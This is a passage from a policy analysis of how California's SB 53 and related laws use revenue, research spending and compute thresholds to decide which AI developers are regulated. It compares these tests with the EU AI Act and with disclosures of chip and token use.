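The delay is a problem because AI revenue can grow quickly. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, though it found weak evidence of a slowdown to sevenfold after July 2025. A developer growing tenfold could have revenue of $490 million in one calendar year and $4.9 billion in the next, yet still be treated as below the threshold until the following January. A test based on the last four quarters, checked every quarter, would shorten the delay without requiring developers to calculate anything new.

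#### What counts as gross revenue

SB 53 does not define gross revenue, which could matter for developers that sell through cloud companies. Suppose customers pay a cloud company $600 million to use a developer's model, and the cloud company keeps $150 million. Under American accounting rules, the developer records $600 million of revenue if it controls the service before the customer receives it. If the cloud company controls it, the developer records only the $450 million it is due.

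The developer could therefore fall on either side of the $500 million line with the same model and customers. The word "gross" suggests the state might count the full $600 million, but a developer just above the line would have reason to argue otherwise.

### A laboratory with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024 without a product. At the prices in the earlier example, that would pay for seven training runs at California's compute threshold. Investment does not count as revenue, so a laboratory like this could train the world's most capable model and still be classed as a smaller developer.

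If it never released the model, it would not even have to publish the basic facts, because that duty starts when a developer makes a model available to someone else. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements, but it would not need a safety framework or have to send California a summary of the risks from using the model internally.

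The gap resembles the one in merger law, where turnover tests miss young companies with few sales. It may be less serious here because a laboratory with very expensive training runs will usually need customers eventually. But it could go several years without them, and a laboratory whose investors expect it to reach superintelligence first might choose to delay sales.

### Developers inside larger groups

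The affiliate rule works well for a developer inside a large company, because the company can't avoid the rule by putting its model in a separate subsidiary. If a carmaker with $50 billion of sales sets up an AI subsidiary with no sales, the subsidiary counts as large as soon as it starts training a frontier model.

The rule also counts revenue from a company's affiliates. Before SpaceX bought xAI, Elon Musk held a majority of the votes in both, so they were probably affiliates. If so, SpaceX's revenue from rockets and satellites would have counted towards xAI's total.

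A cloud company that owns 30 percent of a developer in non-voting shares and supplies all its chips has influence without control, so the two are probably not affiliates and the cloud company's sales do not count toward the revenue threshold. This would make no difference to Anthropic today, because its own revenue is far above the threshold. But a start-up with a very rich backer could still count as a smaller developer, even if the backer could stop its next training run.

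### Models that never leave the company

A developer may use its best model only internally, for instance to write code or run experiments. If using AI to improve AI is the core of Anthropic's plan, as Mowshowitz argues, the models that matter most for its future might not be the ones it sells. Company accounts show almost nothing about such models, because the models bring in no sales and their costs are combined with the rest of the company's research spending.

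Suppose two developers can each process 100 trillion tokens a month. One sells 90 trillion to customers and keeps 10 trillion for its own research, while the other sells 50 trillion and keeps 50 trillion. If they charge the same prices, the first has almost twice the revenue, but the second has five times as much capacity for AI-assisted research. The second developer's smaller sales could still make it look weaker.

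SB 53 partly closes this gap. A large developer's public framework must explain how it manages risks from internal use, and the developer must send California a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish these assessments, but lawmakers removed that requirement. The public can therefore read a developer's general policy without learning which internal models it has or how capable they are.

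Under SB 53's incident rules, a developer whose frontier model weights are stolen has to report the theft itself as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The developer would probably have no asset to write down either, because it expensed the training. A listed company might have to tell its investors about a serious theft, but a private one could lose control of its most important technology without the loss appearing in its accounts or its SB 53 reports.

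### The case for sparing small firms

California's legislature wanted to address serious risks from the most advanced AI while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A large company can assign a team to write a framework and assess risks, but the same work might occupy one of a start-up's ten employees. Heavy rules could increase concentration by making it harder for newcomers to compete.

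The compute test already exempts start-ups that train modest models, for which this argument is strong. The revenue test helps developers that can carry out a training run costing roughly $100 million but have less than $500 million in sales. Some will be laboratories that have raised large investments, and hiring a few people to write a safety framework would add little to their costs. Others might be universities or non-profits with donated compute and little cash. New York separately exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, which seems a more precise way to protect them.

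Revenue has practical advantages because a developer's accountants already calculate it and the developer knows the figure soon after the year ends. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered and whether outsiders can check. Revenue is hard for outsiders to check when a developer is private.

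The legislature also acknowledged that smaller companies might one day develop dangerous models and that it might then need another law. The department can recommend changes to the definitions but can't make them itself. Lawmakers removed an earlier provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose choosing which developers to regulate based on the whole company instead of any one model. One possible trigger is a developer's annual spending on AI research and development.

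They argue that training compute is becoming a less reliable sign of what a model can do, because developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute after training to let it work on a question for longer. Some risks also come from the organisation as a whole. Poor security could let someone steal research secrets, for example, and a careless laboratory might misuse a model it never releases.

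SB 53 already goes partway towards this approach, because it makes the developer responsible for a safety framework that covers all its frontier models. But none of the law's duties apply until a developer trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A research-spending trigger could cover a laboratory that spends billions on many smaller models, as well as one with no sales.

A financial threshold would also miss a small team that built a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by starting from weights that another developer had published. Supporters could reply that no financial test will find such a team, and that regulators should focus on the companies most likely to reach new capabilities first. That reply is reasonable if the most dangerous capabilities appear first at the companies that spend the most, but it is weaker if others can copy those capabilities within months, because the law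 would then exempt the copies.

#### Could a developer reclassify its research?

Accounting rules define research and development but not the AI part of it, and a developer has some freedom in how it classifies its costs. If a law applied to anyone who spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, the same developer could report $1.15 billion or $850 million, and so fall on either side of the threshold.

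| Spending, $ million | Counted as research, broad approach | Counted as research, narrow approach |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training and experiments | 600 | 600 |
| Researchers' pay | 250 | 250 |
| Adapting released models for customers | 200 | 0, treated as a cost of sales |
| Building internal tools | 100 | 0, recorded as a software asset |
| Total | 1,150 | 850 |

Leasing chips could change the total too. In the earlier lease example, the payments include $7.9 billion of interest, which companies do not report as research if the contract is a finance lease under American rules. Strauss and O'Reilly note that leasing equipment also spreads costs differently over time than buying cloud services does. A developer could therefore report less research spending without doing less research.

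A developer would have some reasons not to lower its reported research spending. Auditors check the accounts, tax credits reward research spending, and investors may see a sudden fall as a sign of weakness. How a developer classifies its costs matters only if it is near the threshold. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, so no plausible reclassification would bring it below $1 billion a year.

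Deciding what counts as AI research is probably harder. Nvidia spent $6.3 billion on research in three months, mostly to develop chips and the software that runs on them. A broad definition would make Nvidia one of the world's largest AI developers, while a narrow one might leave out chip research that makes training much cheaper. A drug company that spends $2 billion using AI to look for medicines could raise the same question.

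Lawmakers could avoid much of this by counting the compute a company uses to develop general-purpose models and pricing it at market rates. The result would then be the same whether a cloud company charged its AI laboratory $1 or $3 an hour for chips. But the figure would no longer come from the company's accounts, so someone would have to check how the company used its chips.

### The EU's compute test

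The EU's AI Act sets no minimum revenue for its strictest rules on general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). At the earlier prices, that much computation would cost about $14 million.

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need:

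6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The model's developer would face the EU's stricter rules even with no sales, but would not be a frontier developer in California. The EU test would therefore cover many more well-funded start-ups, perhaps including some that can't easily afford the extra work.

A developer can argue to the European Commission that a model above the Act's threshold doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it because of its abilities or its number of users. This flexibility makes the test less predictable than California's, but it lets the Commission respond when a smaller model turns out to be unusually capable. The Act mainly applies to models that developers put on the European market, so it might not cover a model that a developer used only for its own research.

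### Looking at compute and capability directly

Governments and researchers have other ways to find out who has compute or capable models, each with a different audience.

| Source of information | Who sees it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reports under the EU's AI Act | The Commission, with a public list of models | Training compute for individual models |
| Epoch AI's chip estimates | Everyone | Chips that companies own or use |
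| Government tests before release | The testers and the developer, unless they publish results | What a model can do |
| Token and capacity figures, if required | Investors and the public | Use by customers and computing capacity delivered |

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the EU's compute threshold, or of learning that it will. This gives the Commission information about models that might barely appear in company accounts. But the developer calculates the figure itself, and the total for one model doesn't show how much compute the developer has left. A developer with enough compute for one run of 10²⁶ operations and another with enough for ten might report the same number for their latest models.

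Epoch AI builds its chip estimates from sources such as chipmakers' sales and buyers' disclosures. Anyone can use the estimates, which include companies that publish no accounts. They are least reliable when a chipmaker doesn't name its customers or when a company buys through intermediaries. Chips may also spend months in a warehouse while their owner waits for a building or electricity, so sales can overstate the capacity companies can use today.

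Government testing comes closest to measuring what a model can do. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, both then under earlier names, tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the institutes published their findings about four weeks after the release. Such testing depends largely on developers' cooperation, and testers may have only a short time with a model. They may also miss abilities that users later discover, and may never receive a model that a developer keeps for itself.

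#### Tokens and delivered capacity

Strauss and O'Reilly want developers that sell shares to the public to report how many tokens they process for customers, along with revenue and cost per token. They compare this with American rules that require oil and gas producers to report their output, prices and production costs. They also want Anthropic to disclose how much of its contracted computing capacity has arrived and is in use.

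Figures on delivered capacity would be particularly useful because Anthropic typically signs contracts 12 to 18 months before it needs the compute. If a developer reported 5 gigawatts under contract, 2 delivered and 1.8 in use, outsiders could see that it could run only 2 gigawatts now.

Token counts are harder to compare than barrels of oil. One developer's software might divide a document into 1,000 tokens and another's might divide it into 1,300, which is why Strauss and O'Reilly call for a common definition. Even with a common definition, a token from a small, cheap model would count the same as one from the most capable model. Separate figures for each model would help, although developers might object that competitors could use the figures to work out their costs.

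Strauss and O'Reilly's proposal would also leave out internal use, because it counts only tokens processed for customers. A regulator could ask for the number of tokens used internally as well. The New York office that administers the RAISE Act may consider further reporting requirements for safety and transparency, and might be able to use that power to request this number. Private developers would then have to report too, whereas the proposal relies on securities rules and would reach only developers that sell shares to the public.

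### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimated that Google owned more AI chips than any other company at the end of 2025, and that the largest American cloud and internet companies together owned well over half of the world's AI chip capacity. These ownership shares don't show who trains models on the chips, because cloud companies rent many of them to developers.

Spending gives a rough comparison of how much compute OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest renters, use. OpenAI's leaked accounts suggest that it paid Microsoft around $16 billion in 2025, while Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $7.33 billion. OpenAI may therefore have used about twice as much compute. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's payments to Microsoft may include things other than compute, OpenAI also bought compute elsewhere, and the two developers may have paid different prices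 for different chips.

Google and Meta are harder to place among users because the chips they own serve many purposes. A chip in a Google data centre might train Gemini, rank search results or run a customer's software, and the company's accounts do not separate these uses.

An invented market with three cloud companies and one developer shows why the difference matters.

| Company | Share of chips owned | Share of chips used |
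|---|---|---|
| Cloud company A | 40% | 20% |
| Cloud company B | 30% | 10% |
| Cloud company C | 30% | 20% |
| Developer | 0% | 50% |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 3,400 for both columns, so ownership and use are equally concentrated. However, the developer is the largest user and owns none of the chips. It could train the biggest model this month, but Company A could make the next one much harder to train by not renewing a contract that supplies 40 percent of the developer's chips.

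Anthropic is close to this developer's position because it owns very little of the equipment it uses. It would rank far below companies that have never trained a frontier model in a list of chip owners.
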